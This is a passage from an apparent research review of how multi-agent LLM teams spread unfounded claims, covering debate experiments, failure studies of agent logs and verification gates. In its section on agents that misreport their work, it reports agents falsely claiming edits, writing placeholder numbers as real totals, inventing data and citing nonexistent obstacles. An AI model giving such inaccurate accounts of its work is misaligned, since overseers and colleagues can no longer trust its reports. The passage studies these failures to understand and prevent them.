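Yan and colleagues scripted the liar to always name the object's second-to-last location, where at least one honest agent had last seen it. An agent that guessed might name a place where nobody had seen the object, which the others could reject more easily. The liar also kept to one story through three rounds, whereas a guessing agent might change its answer, or withdraw it when asked how it knew. But each team had only one scripted liar, and the agents knew that at most one of them was unreliable. Several copies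 of one model could all make the same unfounded guess, and listeners would then take their agreement for confirmation.

The design also excluded what may be the story's most natural unfounded claim. Mason last saw the turnip in the green bottle, and an agent in his position could easily report that it is still there. Yan and colleagues had honest agents report only where they had last seen the object, and warned everyone that this might not be its final location. In ordinary work, agents often drop such qualifications. The experiment by Becker and colleagues is closer to ordinary work, but its misinformed agents had a passage to rely on, so their false answers were mostly honest mistakes.

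A useful small variation on the turnip experiment would hide the last move from Hannah but still require her to name a final location. The researchers could then compare the result with the version in which she left only a placeholder, which barely hurt the team's performance.

There is some evidence that listeners would not discount such a witness enough. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma model and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions with four options, along with the answer of a predictor that the prompt described as right 25 percent of the time. That is no better than chance, so the predictor's answer should have changed nothing. Both models moved substantially towards it, even when the prompt described the predictor as never right and they should have ruled its answer out. At least for these two models, an agent that admitted to guessing would still have changed what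 its listeners believed.

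## Experiments on debate: when discussion makes answers worse

Agents that give another agent's guess too much weight might do better if they could argue about it first. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) proposed a procedure for this, in which agents read one another's reasoning. A model that makes something up often makes up something different the next time, so one agent's invention should stand out beside the others' answers. Du and co-authors hoped the agents would then correct such mistakes, and they reported gains in arithmetic and strategic reasoning.

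Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used the same procedure:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent gets the question again, together with its own previous answer and the other agents' answers and reasoning, and gives an updated answer. All the agents do this at the same time.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
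4. The most common final answer becomes the team's answer.

Steps 1 and 4 alone amount to an ordinary vote, so measuring the effect of discussion requires comparing the final vote with a vote on the first answers. Comparing the final vote with a single model's answer would attribute any effect of voting to the discussion.

Wynn and colleagues compared the accuracy of a team's vote before and after two rounds of discussion, using teams of three made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B models. On their own, these models got 75, 57 and 42 percent of common-sense questions right. The table shows the results for some of the teams.

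| Team | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

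Discussion lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten teams tested, on general knowledge in seven and in mathematics in four. The team of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost about 7 or 8 points on every test, even though Llama, the stronger model, had the majority. Many of the other changes are no larger than the standard errors of about 2 points, so the safest reading is that discussion made little difference for teams with mostly GPT-4o-mini agents.

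In many teams, accuracy kept falling as the debate went on. Agents changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling the agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer did not reduce the loss of accuracy.

Some of this switching is reasonable. A Llama agent that is right 57 percent of the time should consider a different answer when two other agents agree on it, even though it will sometimes abandon a correct answer as a result. Whether switching does harm overall depends on how many wrong answers it also corrects.

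### Lost answers and repaired answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measure the effect of discussion with two rates. The vulnerability rate $v$ is the share of agents with a right answer that switch to a wrong one in the next round, and the recovery rate $r$ is the share with a wrong answer that switch to a right one. The repair rule for chains has the same two unknowns. If a share $a$ of the agents is right before a round, a share $va$ lose a right answer and a share $r(1-a)$ gain one, so the round raises accuracy only if $a$ is below $r/(r+v)$. If $v$ is 10 percent and $r$ is 20 percent, for example, accuracy rises only if fewer than two thirds of the agents are right before the round.

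| Right before the round | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Right after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| 60 | 6 | 8 | 62 |
| 80 | 8 | 4 | 76 |
| 90 | 9 | 2 | 83 |

In every row, a wrong answer is twice as likely to change as a right one, but the round still lowers accuracy when more than two-thirds of the agents start out right, because there are more right answers to lose. So although Wynn and colleagues observed more changes from right to wrong than the reverse, this does not prove that wrong arguments persuade agents more easily than right ones.

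Bertalanič and Fortuna measured both rates in teams of ten copies of the same small model. One test, GSM-Hard, consists of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. The other, MMLU-Hard, has multiple-choice questions on physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. The break-even column equals $r/(r+v)$.

| Model and test | Vulnerability | Recovery | Break-even accuracy | Average agent's accuracy after the last round |
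|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 10.9% | 8.0% | 42% | 36.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 10.7% | 13% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Hard | 12.9% | 18.9% | 59% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 21.4% | 15.8% | 42% | 43.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 14.8% | 17.7% | 54% | 59.0% |

If the rates stay the same, further rounds would move the agents towards the break-even value. In five of the six rows the agents are already within six points of it, so a longer debate would probably change little.

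The rates do not show that the other agents caused the changes, because a model may also change its answer when it rereads its own work. When Qwen revised its GSM-Hard answers without seeing other agents' answers, its vulnerability was 6.2 percent, nearly the same as in debate.

### Discussion compared with a second look

For this reason, Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran each team without discussion. In one version, each agent saw only its own previous answer and revised it. In another, each agent read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. Each version had three rounds, including the initial answers, and ended with a vote by ten agents.

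On MMLU-Hard, Ministral teams got 62.0 percent right after debating and 65.3 percent after revising alone. The difference is only ten answers out of 300, which means little by itself. But revising alone did better than debate for all three models on both tests, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text.

On GSM-Hard, Qwen was right 63.2 percent of the time with irrelevant reasoning, compared with 58.8 percent in debate, where the reasoning was relevant, and 25.6 percent with a single first answer. Most of the apparent benefit of debate in this case therefore came from trying again and then voting.

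Ministral did by far the worst on GSM-Hard. It got 48.3 percent right when its agents revised alone but only 20.7 percent when they debated, less than the 24.7 percent for a single answer. Solo revision succeeded and debate failed in 100 cases. In 96 of them, at least one debater had started with the right answer, and in 56 a majority had.

The limit on answer length may explain some of this. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited Ministral to 350 tokens (fragments of words) on MMLU-Hard, 82 percent of its answers in the last round of debate were unreadable, mostly because they broke off before stating a result. Under that limit, debate scored 26 points lower than solo revision. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank to 3 points. The GSM-Hard runs kept the shorter limit. Nearly all the answers there were readable, but the agents may have had too little room to address the arguments of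 nine other agents.

The results for Qwen and Llama reveal a different kind of damage.

| Model and test | Average agent, debate | Team vote, debate | Average agent, alone | Team vote, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 56.1% | 58.8% | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 36.9% | 39.3% | 32.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Hard | 59.9% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.4% | 47.7% |

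In three of these four rows, the average agent was more accurate after debating than after revising alone, but the team was less accurate. The vote added 4 to 9 points when agents had revised alone and less than 3 when they had debated. Debaters copy one another and come to make the same mistakes, so a vote can correct little. This is to be expected, since Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are independent.

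Bertalanič and Fortuna describe this copying as sycophancy and report that up to 85.5 percent of the agents in their main experiments adopted the most common answer. That number overstates how often agents gave in, because it counts every agent whose answer matches the majority's, including those that held it from the start. In a later trial with a reasoning model, the figure reached 97.4 percent in a round where only 2.2 percent of agents changed their answers.

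### How much of the gain comes from voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that most of the gains attributed to debate come from voting. They tested five agents on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy was 72.1 percent for a single agent, 76.9 percent for a vote without discussion, and 73.8 percent for the best form of debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9 percent.

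Qwen's result depends heavily on one of the seven sets, simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99 percent of the time and the debate 76 percent. On the other six, the vote and the debate both average about 73 percent. With Llama, the vote stays about 2 points ahead of the debate even without the arithmetic set.

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason not to expect discussion to help. As an illustration, each agent's leaning can be represented by an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60 percent of the time. Five such agents answer, and each then adds a matching ball to its urn for every answer, including its own. On average, three of the five answers are right, so each urn then holds six right balls out of ten, and the chance of a right answer is still 60 percent. If four answers happen to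 be right, that chance rises to 70 percent, and if only two are, it falls to 50 percent.

In general, if an agent's urn holds $S$ balls, a share $p$ of them right, and it reads $n$ answers that are each right with probability $p$, its expected share afterwards is

$$\frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. By this argument, discussion raises or lowers accuracy in individual debates but leaves it unchanged on average.

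The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. An agent that could tell good arguments from bad ones would give more weight to right answers than to wrong ones, and its accuracy would rise. Only experiments can show whether real discussions do better than the theorem predicts. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the average agent's accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But the unequal vulnerability and recovery rates that Bertalanič and Fortuna measured show that average accuracy can also rise or fall.

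Choi and colleagues then had a program lock in every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, which reduces vulnerability to zero. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71 to 83 percent. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, and it also preserved lucky guesses, so the 12 points are an upper limit on what agents could gain by never abandoning a right answer.

Debate did slightly better in a larger comparison, *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which tested a debate among three agents against a vote among five separate answers on seven sets of text questions. Debate scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher for four of the five models and 0.2 points lower for the fifth. An adversarial form, in which one agent has to contradict the other even when the other is right, did much worse. With Llama 3.1 8B it scored 38.2 percent, compared with 51.0 percent for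 a single plain answer.

Li, Duan and colleagues also read 100 failed debates. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's false assumption. In another 17, the right answer came up but was not selected in the end. Some of the remaining 18 had deteriorated into repetition or formatting errors, so fewer than 18 could be cases where an agent with the right answer gave in to a mistaken group.

This result makes agents seem to give in to a majority less often than discussions of sycophancy suggest. But the researchers examined only failures, and they did not report what a vote on the first answers would have produced in the same cases. Three copies of a model that start with the same false assumption would have been wrong without any discussion. The 65 percent figure is therefore evidence that debate often fails to remove a shared error, but it doesn't measure how often debate creates one.

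### One agent and a mistaken group

Group pressure is easier to study when the experimenter controls what the group says. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent read answers from five peer agents, each with a short justification, and then decide. The researchers instructed between zero and five of the peers to argue for the same wrong answer.

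Some of the questions were about people in a short text. One version of the text stated the answer, and the other left it out, which made "unknown" the right answer. The table shows how often the deciding agent was right when the people differed in race or ethnicity. OpenAI's o4-mini reasons before it answers, and GPT-4o does not.

| Colleagues arguing for the wrong answer | Text states the answer: GPT-4o | Text states the answer: o4-mini | Text leaves it open: GPT-4o | Text leaves it open: o4-mini |
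|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 79% | 88% | 88% | 67% |
| 4 | 60% | 83% | 47% | 55% |
| 5 | 52% | 72% | 24% | 28% |

One or two mistaken colleagues out of five made almost no difference, but three did. The open questions are the closest match to unfounded claims, because the mistaken colleagues named a person when the text gave no basis for naming anyone. When all five did so, both models switched away from the correct answer, "unknown", in roughly three-quarters of cases.

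Reasoning helped when the deciding agent could find the answer in the text. When the text contained no answer, o4-mini resisted mistaken agents no better than GPT-4o overall, and did worse when there were three of them.

These figures probably overstate how easily a group can sway an agent that would answer correctly on its own. Ko and colleagues told the deciding agent to base its choice on the other agents' responses, so it was partly following instructions when it sided with the majority. The mistaken agents also all gave the same wrong answer. Independent errors would often be spread across several answers, though less so if the agents are copies of one model.

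A single mistaken agent had more influence when it wrote more. Extending its justification from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score by about 10 points on questions whose text stated the answer. Mistaken agents built on stronger models also generally did more damage. Wynn and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2025 experiment by Agarwal and Khanna, in which a judge model often chose a confident, emotional false answer over a calm, true one, and did so with high confidence.

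In a real debate, the agent under pressure has often made the same mistake as the group. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, followed agents that began a round in a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer in 34.4 percent of these cases, and GPT-5 mini did so in 30.0 percent. In one team, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6 percent. Agents that began in a right majority kept their answer more than 97 percent of the time. An agent's chance of being misled or corrected thus depends on the answers of the agents around it, and agreement preserves false answers as well as true ones.

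### When debate helps

The same study contains the strongest evidence in favour of debate. Its agents solved puzzles about characters who are knights, knaves or spies. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. Three agents each proposed a full solution, then discussed the characters one at a time. After each discussion, they could revise their view of that character.

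The teams solved 17.3 percent of the four-character puzzles before discussion and 69.3 percent afterwards. With eight characters, the figure rose from 3.3 to 36.0 percent. The team figures before discussion are misleadingly low because Wu and colleagues combined the agents' votes character by character, so the combined answer may mix three solutions and match none of them. The average agent still improved greatly on four-character puzzles, from 35.3 to 77.1 percent.

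It is uncertain how much of this gain came from the other agents' arguments. The main comparison didn't include agents that worked through the puzzle character by character on their own. That extra work could produce much of the gain, as it did for the models that revised alone in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment.

Even so, these puzzles suit debate unusually well because anyone can check a proposed solution. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of Rachel and Violet is telling the truth. Finding the solution takes some work, but if one agent proposes that Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave and the fourth character, Peter, is the one spy, the other agents can quickly confirm that every statement fits. This gives a correct proposal an advantage over a wrong one, which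 the urn model leaves out. Agents arguing about a cost figure can't check it unless one of them opens the filing.

The other successes are smaller and less consistent. Bertalanič and Fortuna tried a reasoning model, Qwen3 8B, on 100 questions from each of their tests. On MMLU-Hard, it scored 90 percent after debate, 87 percent after revising alone and 86 percent with a vote on the first answers. In the first round of discussion, 3.3 percent of agents changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and 0.6 percent from right to wrong. On GSM-Hard, debate scored one point lower than the vote.

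Debate may improve a team's answers on one subject and worsen them on another. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents got 62.0 percent right on GSM-Hard when it debated and 50.0 percent when its members revised alone. On MMLU-Hard, it got 48.0 percent with debate and 54.5 percent with solo revision. Choi and colleagues gave agents different professional roles and found that debate scored 84 percent on medical questions, compared with 82 percent for voting, but 80 percent on school mathematics, compared with 94 percent for voting.

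Most of these experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, with 7 to 14 billion parameters or from the GPT-4o generation. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, did not solve the problem in two studies. Choi and colleagues found no form of debate with this model that beat a plain vote. In the experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna, it scored 58.6 percent on GSM-Hard after debate and 63.0 percent after revising alone. None of its agents abandoned a right answer in the last round of debate, but 96.5 percent of them already agreed by then, and no team changed its answer.

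More capable models seem to resist bad claims better. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, the stronger models escaped from a wrong majority eight to ten times as often as the weakest. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 resisted the groups better than Llama 3.1 8B, although it still gave up more than a quarter of its right answers. No debate study described here tested the leading models of late 2026. Anyone who runs a debate with them can check whether it helps by using questions with known answers and comparing the debate's results with a vote on the models' initial answers. This takes almost no extra work because every debate begins with independent answers.

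## Records of working systems: how often unfounded claims cause failures nobody planted

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agent would be wrong and what it would claim. This makes a false claim easy to trace, but it doesn't show how often agents make such claims in ordinary work. To find out, researchers run a system on normal tasks, log every message and tool use, and look for what went wrong.

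### Reading the logs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents, at first on just over 200 tasks. The collection has since grown to more than 1,600 runs. Six experts read logs without a fixed list of categories, described each failure and grouped similar ones. They then compared their labels, rewrote the definitions where they disagreed, and ended up with 14 kinds of failure.

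The usual measure of agreement between two such readers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of runs on which the readers agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. If two readers each find a certain failure in 20 percent of runs, they would agree on 68 percent of runs by chance ($0.2^2 + 0.8^2$). The human experts reached a kappa of 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model, which labelled logs on a larger scale, reached 0.77 when compared with people. With a kappa of 0.77, the two readers in the example would disagree on about 7 percent of all runs, which is a lot when each finds the failure in only 20 percent.

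Deciding what caused a failure is harder still. In the Boeing example, either correcting the researcher's figure or giving the reviewer the filing would have saved the report. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes methods for finding the responsible agent and step by working out what would have happened if a step had gone differently, in some cases by replaying the run. Such a test would find at least two causes for the Boeing failure. Replays are also noisy. A team that succeeds 40 percent of the time will succeed in about 40 percent of replays even if the changed step had no influence.

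### Fourteen kinds of failure

The table gives each kind of failure as a share of all those Cemri and colleagues report for the first collection. The last column is a judgement based on the definitions and isn't part of their study.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Connection with unfounded claims |
|---|---|---|
| Agents check the result incompletely or not at all | 6.8% | direct |
| Agents check the result wrongly | 6.7% | direct |
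| An agent's actions don't match its stated reasoning | 14.0% | possible |
| An agent doesn't ask when something is unclear | 11.7% | possible |
| An agent withholds information | 1.7% | possible |
| Agents repeat finished steps | 17.1% | little or none |
| An agent disobeys the task's requirements | 11.0% | little or none |
| Agents don't recognise when to stop | 9.8% | little or none |
| Agents stop too early | 7.8% | little or none |
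| Agents drift away from the task | 7.2% | little or none |
| Agents lose part of the conversation | 3.3% | little or none |
| Agents restart the conversation | 2.3% | little or none |
| An agent disobeys its assigned role | 0.5% | little or none |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 0.2% | little or none |

About 59 percent of the failures therefore have little or nothing to do with false claims. Missing or faulty checks account for 13.5 percent, and another 27 percent may involve an unfounded claim. For instance, an agent that doesn't ask about an unclear instruction has to assume an answer, and other agents may then treat the assumption as settled.

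The list has no category for false statements, so a false claim appears only through its effects. In one run, agents wrote a chess program, and the agent responsible for checking it tested only whether the code compiled, not whether the program followed the rules of chess. Its approval, like the reviewer's praise for the Boeing report, gave little reason to trust the work. In another run, an agent in charge of phone functions knew what kind of username a login required but didn't tell its supervisor, which kept trying the wrong kind.

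The rarest failure is ignoring another agent, at 0.2 percent. This fits the experiments in which agents readily adopted what others told them. The rate may also be low because it is harder to notice in a log that an agent ignored something than that it repeated a step.

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the failures found, not of runs. They don't show how often a faulty check occurs, or how often a run succeeds despite one. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same 14 categories to failed and successful runs of an agent system that carries out investigations.

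| Model | Faulty checks in failed runs | Faulty checks in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Repeated steps, the most common failure in the first table, did little to distinguish failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, they appeared in 71 percent of failed runs and 59 percent of successful ones. By this comparison, faulty checking matters more than its small share of failures suggests. But part of the gap in faulty checking between failed and successful runs follows from its definition, because a check that approves a wrong result will look faulty afterwards, while an equally careless check of a correct result may go unnoticed.

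The share of each kind of failure also depends on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that belong to different owners and keep their own private data. Three of the 14 kinds of failure (repeated steps, lost conversation and restarts) have no counterpart there, because they require agents to share one process. Those three make up 23 percent of failures in Cemri and colleagues' data. Other failures arise only between owners, such as when an agent never discovers that another has the ability it needs.

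### Guesses in failed and successful debates

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked more directly at what agents tell one another. They ran teams of three to seven agents, using open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. The teams gave wrong answers to 3,543 tasks, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these in which discussion went beyond one round. A small OpenAI model summarised each log and did most of the labelling, and each debate could get several labels.

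- In 764 failed debates (24 percent), an agent guessed or relied on an unsupported assumption.
- In 567 (18 percent), an agent backed its answer with weak or fabricated evidence.
- In 1,053 (33 percent), agents agreed because others agreed, without checking.

The counts depend on how the labels are defined. Only one of 3,211 debates got the label "sycophancy", though Bertalanič and Fortuna used that word for what most of their agents did. Much of the same behaviour is probably counted here as agreement without checking.

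Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer. The comparison leaves out the programming tasks.

| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors, including guesses | 35% | 35% |
| Errors in the use of tools and evidence, including fabrication | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |

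At face value, reasoning and evidence errors are about as likely in debates that succeed as in debates that fail (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so finding one does not help predict whether a debate failed. Pitre and colleagues conclude that teams differ more in whether they recover from mistakes than in whether they make them.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates it. The model that labelled the successful debates didn't know how they had ended, whereas the instructions for labelling the failed ones were written on the assumption that they had failed. The labeller that didn't know the outcome seems to have reported more minor faults. It found communication errors in 35 percent of the successful debates, compared with 18 percent for the failed ones. So the failed debates may have had more reasoning errors even though the reported rates were equal. The researchers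 advise interpreting only large gaps. Also, few readers would say that a team agreed "too early" if it agreed on the right answer.

The clearest result from Pitre and colleagues, which doesn't depend on these labels, is that access to source texts reduced failures. They used two sets of questions that require combining several facts, and ran the same questions with and without the texts. The failure rate was 74.6 percent without them and 36.4 percent with them. Going from three to seven agents made no significant difference. Without source texts, more agents could only add more guesses. One of the prompts for debates without sources told agents to choose an answer even if they were unsure, so some of the guessing in this collection followed instructions.

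The agents also stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, it rose by 5.5 points to 93 in debates that ended with the right answer, and by 10.5 points to 89 in debates that ended with a wrong one. An agent that received only the final answer and the stated confidence would have had little chance of telling whether the answer was right.

### Failures without an error message

Unlike a program that crashes, an agent that produces a false figure usually doesn't alert the next program in line. Ma, Chen and colleagues (*MAESTRO*, 2026) ran twelve example systems for tasks such as stock research, travel planning and answering questions, at least twenty times each, and report that about 75 percent of the failures gave no error signal.

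Only a minority of these silent failures were false claims. Wrong facts made up 28 percent of all failures, missing or too vague output 48 percent, empty answers 16 percent, and crashes, timeouts and other causes 9 percent. The next agent can easily notice an empty answer and may notice a vague one, but a wrong name or number looks like a correct one. GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete and confident wrong answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when it was uncertain.

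Even these categories are uncertain, because language models assigned them. Ma and colleagues had several models judge the same failures, and the judges mostly agreed on whether an answer was right but often disagreed about the kind of failure. One system replied that it could not answer a question about a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly because its tools did not provide the information. One judge classed this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. If judges often count an admission of ignorance as a false claim, the 28 percent is too high.

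A judge that sees only the text can also miss a failure. In some runs, one agent found the right answer but another kept rejecting it until time ran out. The right answer was in the log, so a judge reading the log could mark the run as a success.

### Agents that misreport their own work

The logs include cases in which an agent gives a false account of what it has done. In one run examined by Cemri and colleagues, an editing agent claimed to have changed a file when it hadn't. In another, an agent that runs code returned output that was only an example, and the planning agent took it to mean that a test had passed and acted on that. The claim that the test had passed seems to have begun with the planner, so an agent can introduce an unfounded claim by misreading a message that doesn't make it.

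*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in a forecasting pipeline. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from the earlier ones had any substance. Nobody had planted an error, but the pipeline had no step at which an agent asked what the forecast was based on.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) gives more detail on how such reports come about, though it covers single agents, not teams. Roig had three models, Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, attempt ten office tasks 30 times each. The tasks were ones such as finding a total in a database and writing it to a file. Roig then read and labeled all 900 logs by hand instead of using a model to label them.

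In one task, the agent had to add up a region's sales from data files. Granite tried to run a short program that added 123.45 and 67.89, placeholder numbers made of the digits 1 to 9 in order. The program failed because of a formatting error. Granite then ran a test program that printed "Hello World", which worked, and wrote 191.34, the sum of the two placeholders, into the answer file as the region's total. The number had nothing to do with the sales data, and nothing in the file showed where it came from.

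Other runs went wrong in comparable ways:

- Granite created a database, filled it with invented sample rows and answered the questions from those.
- It guessed that the code for a region was "SW", found no matching orders and reported zero without checking which codes the database used.
- It reported that it could not calculate a total because a required table was missing. No such table existed, but the task didn't need one.

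The last of these shows that "I can't tell" is also a claim, which an agent can make without good reason. A colleague who believed it might search for a lost table.

DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, made a subtler mistake. When a question concerned a company that wasn't in the database, it sometimes reported the figures of a company with a similar name. It often acknowledged the substitution in its reasoning, but the figures went into an answer file, and a second agent reading only that file would have taken them for the right company's.

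Roig attributes this to training that rewards helpfulness. The instructions also played a part, because the grading expected a zero for a missing company and the task never said so. When Roig added a hint to inspect the database first and to answer zero if a company was missing, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 52.9 to 87.5 percent. On a simpler task, an instruction to begin by looking up the database's structure raised Granite's score from 13 to 30 out of 30. Granite could already look up the table names, but without the instruction it guessed first.

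The amount of work may also matter. In 27 of 30 runs with one question, DeepSeek checked which region codes existed. With six questions, it succeeded in only 14 of 30 runs, partly because it checked the possible values in some columns and guessed them in others. A colleague who had seen it check carefully on the short task might have trusted it too much on the long one.

Somebody found each of these cases by comparing an agent's report with a log of what it had done. The log shows whether an edit took place, so a false claim about one is easy to expose. But a guess that happened to be right leaves no failed run to investigate. Readers of a log also can't easily catch an agent that leaves out a fact they don't know it had. This may be one reason why withheld information accounts for so few failures here and so many in the experiments on divided evidence.

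### No rate for deployed systems

None of these studies gives a rate of unfounded claims for systems in commercial use. The tasks come from benchmarks and sample programs, and most of the models were small or already old by late 2026. Cemri and colleagues left out closed commercial platforms because they could not get the logs. Pitre and colleagues selected wrong answers for their main analysis, so their figure of 24 percent for guessing is not a rate for all debates.

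Companies may not know how often unfounded claims cause failures in their own systems. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which about 75 percent of teams that run agent systems in production evaluated them without a benchmark. These teams instead compared versions with one another and used feedback from users and experts. Users report a missing answer more readily than a plausible wrong one. Practitioners do know the problem exists, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists "hallucinated completion" among the failures one company documented from experience with deployed agents.

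## Trials of remedies: checking, recording sources, weighing speakers and proving claims

In the debates that Pitre and colleagues examined, access to source texts roughly halved the failure rate. A team with such a source still has to decide when to consult it. Singh and Pawar tested the timing of checks in their financial pipeline, this time with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role. They ran it with no check, with a check of the finished report, and with a gate at each of the three handovers. A gate is a check that a message must pass before the next agent receives it.

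The same simple program did all the checking by comparing the numbers in the text with reference answers. It attached the correct figure to the message at a gate, but could only flag an error at the end of the pipeline, because no agent was left to correct it.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gates between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
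| Reports without such errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The gates clearly worked, but they had two advantages over the final check. They came earlier, and an agent could act on what they found. The final check could not change the report, so the 2.3-point difference between the first two columns can only be variation between runs. A fairer comparison would send the flagged report back to the writer with the correct figures. That might still do worse than the gates, because someone would have to work out which sentences depended on the wrong number.

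The same reasoning applies to the loss in quality. The gates lowered the consistency score by 0.51 compared with the final check, but by only 0.23 compared with no check. Singh and Pawar traced the loss to gaps in the text. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate intervened, the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one. These gaps make a report worse, but a reader can see them. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct number.

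### Why the gates missed more than predicted

The first gate flagged 75.4 percent of the planted errors, the second 51.7 percent and the third 10.7 percent. The shares that escaped are therefore 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 percent. Singh and Pawar multiply these to predict how many errors survive all three gates:

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 = 0.106$$

The measured figure was 16.2 percent, higher than the product of 10.6 percent. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to errors that the program failed to match because an agent had rounded them or changed their units or format. But the measured escape rates already include such failures, so they alone can't make the product too low.

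The product is too low because the gates' misses were not independent. If they had been, the three gates together would have flagged 89.4 percent of the errors instead of 76.9 percent. The second and third gates caught only about 6 percent of the errors that the first missed (1.5 of 24.6 percentage points), whereas independent gates would have caught 57 percent. All three gates ran the same program with the same answers, so a number in a form that the program could not match got past all of them.

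By this count, 23.1 percent of the planted errors were never flagged, but only 16.2 percent survived. Some wrong numbers drop out of the text without any check. In the runs with no checks, 60.7 percent stayed in. At that rate, the unflagged errors that stayed in would make up about 14 percent of all the planted errors, close to the 16.2 percent Singh and Pawar measured.

They advise designers to prioritize the first gate because it alone caught nearly as many errors as all three together. Their counts of the errors still present at each step make this less certain.

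| Output examined | Errors present, no check | Errors present, gates |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% |

The first gate flagged three-quarters of the errors, yet 70 percent were still in the analyst's output. At least 60 percent of the flagged numbers must therefore have reappeared, perhaps beside the correction. Most of the drop in errors came one step later, after a second gate had repeated the warning. None of the three versions used the first gate alone, so its effect without the others is unknown.

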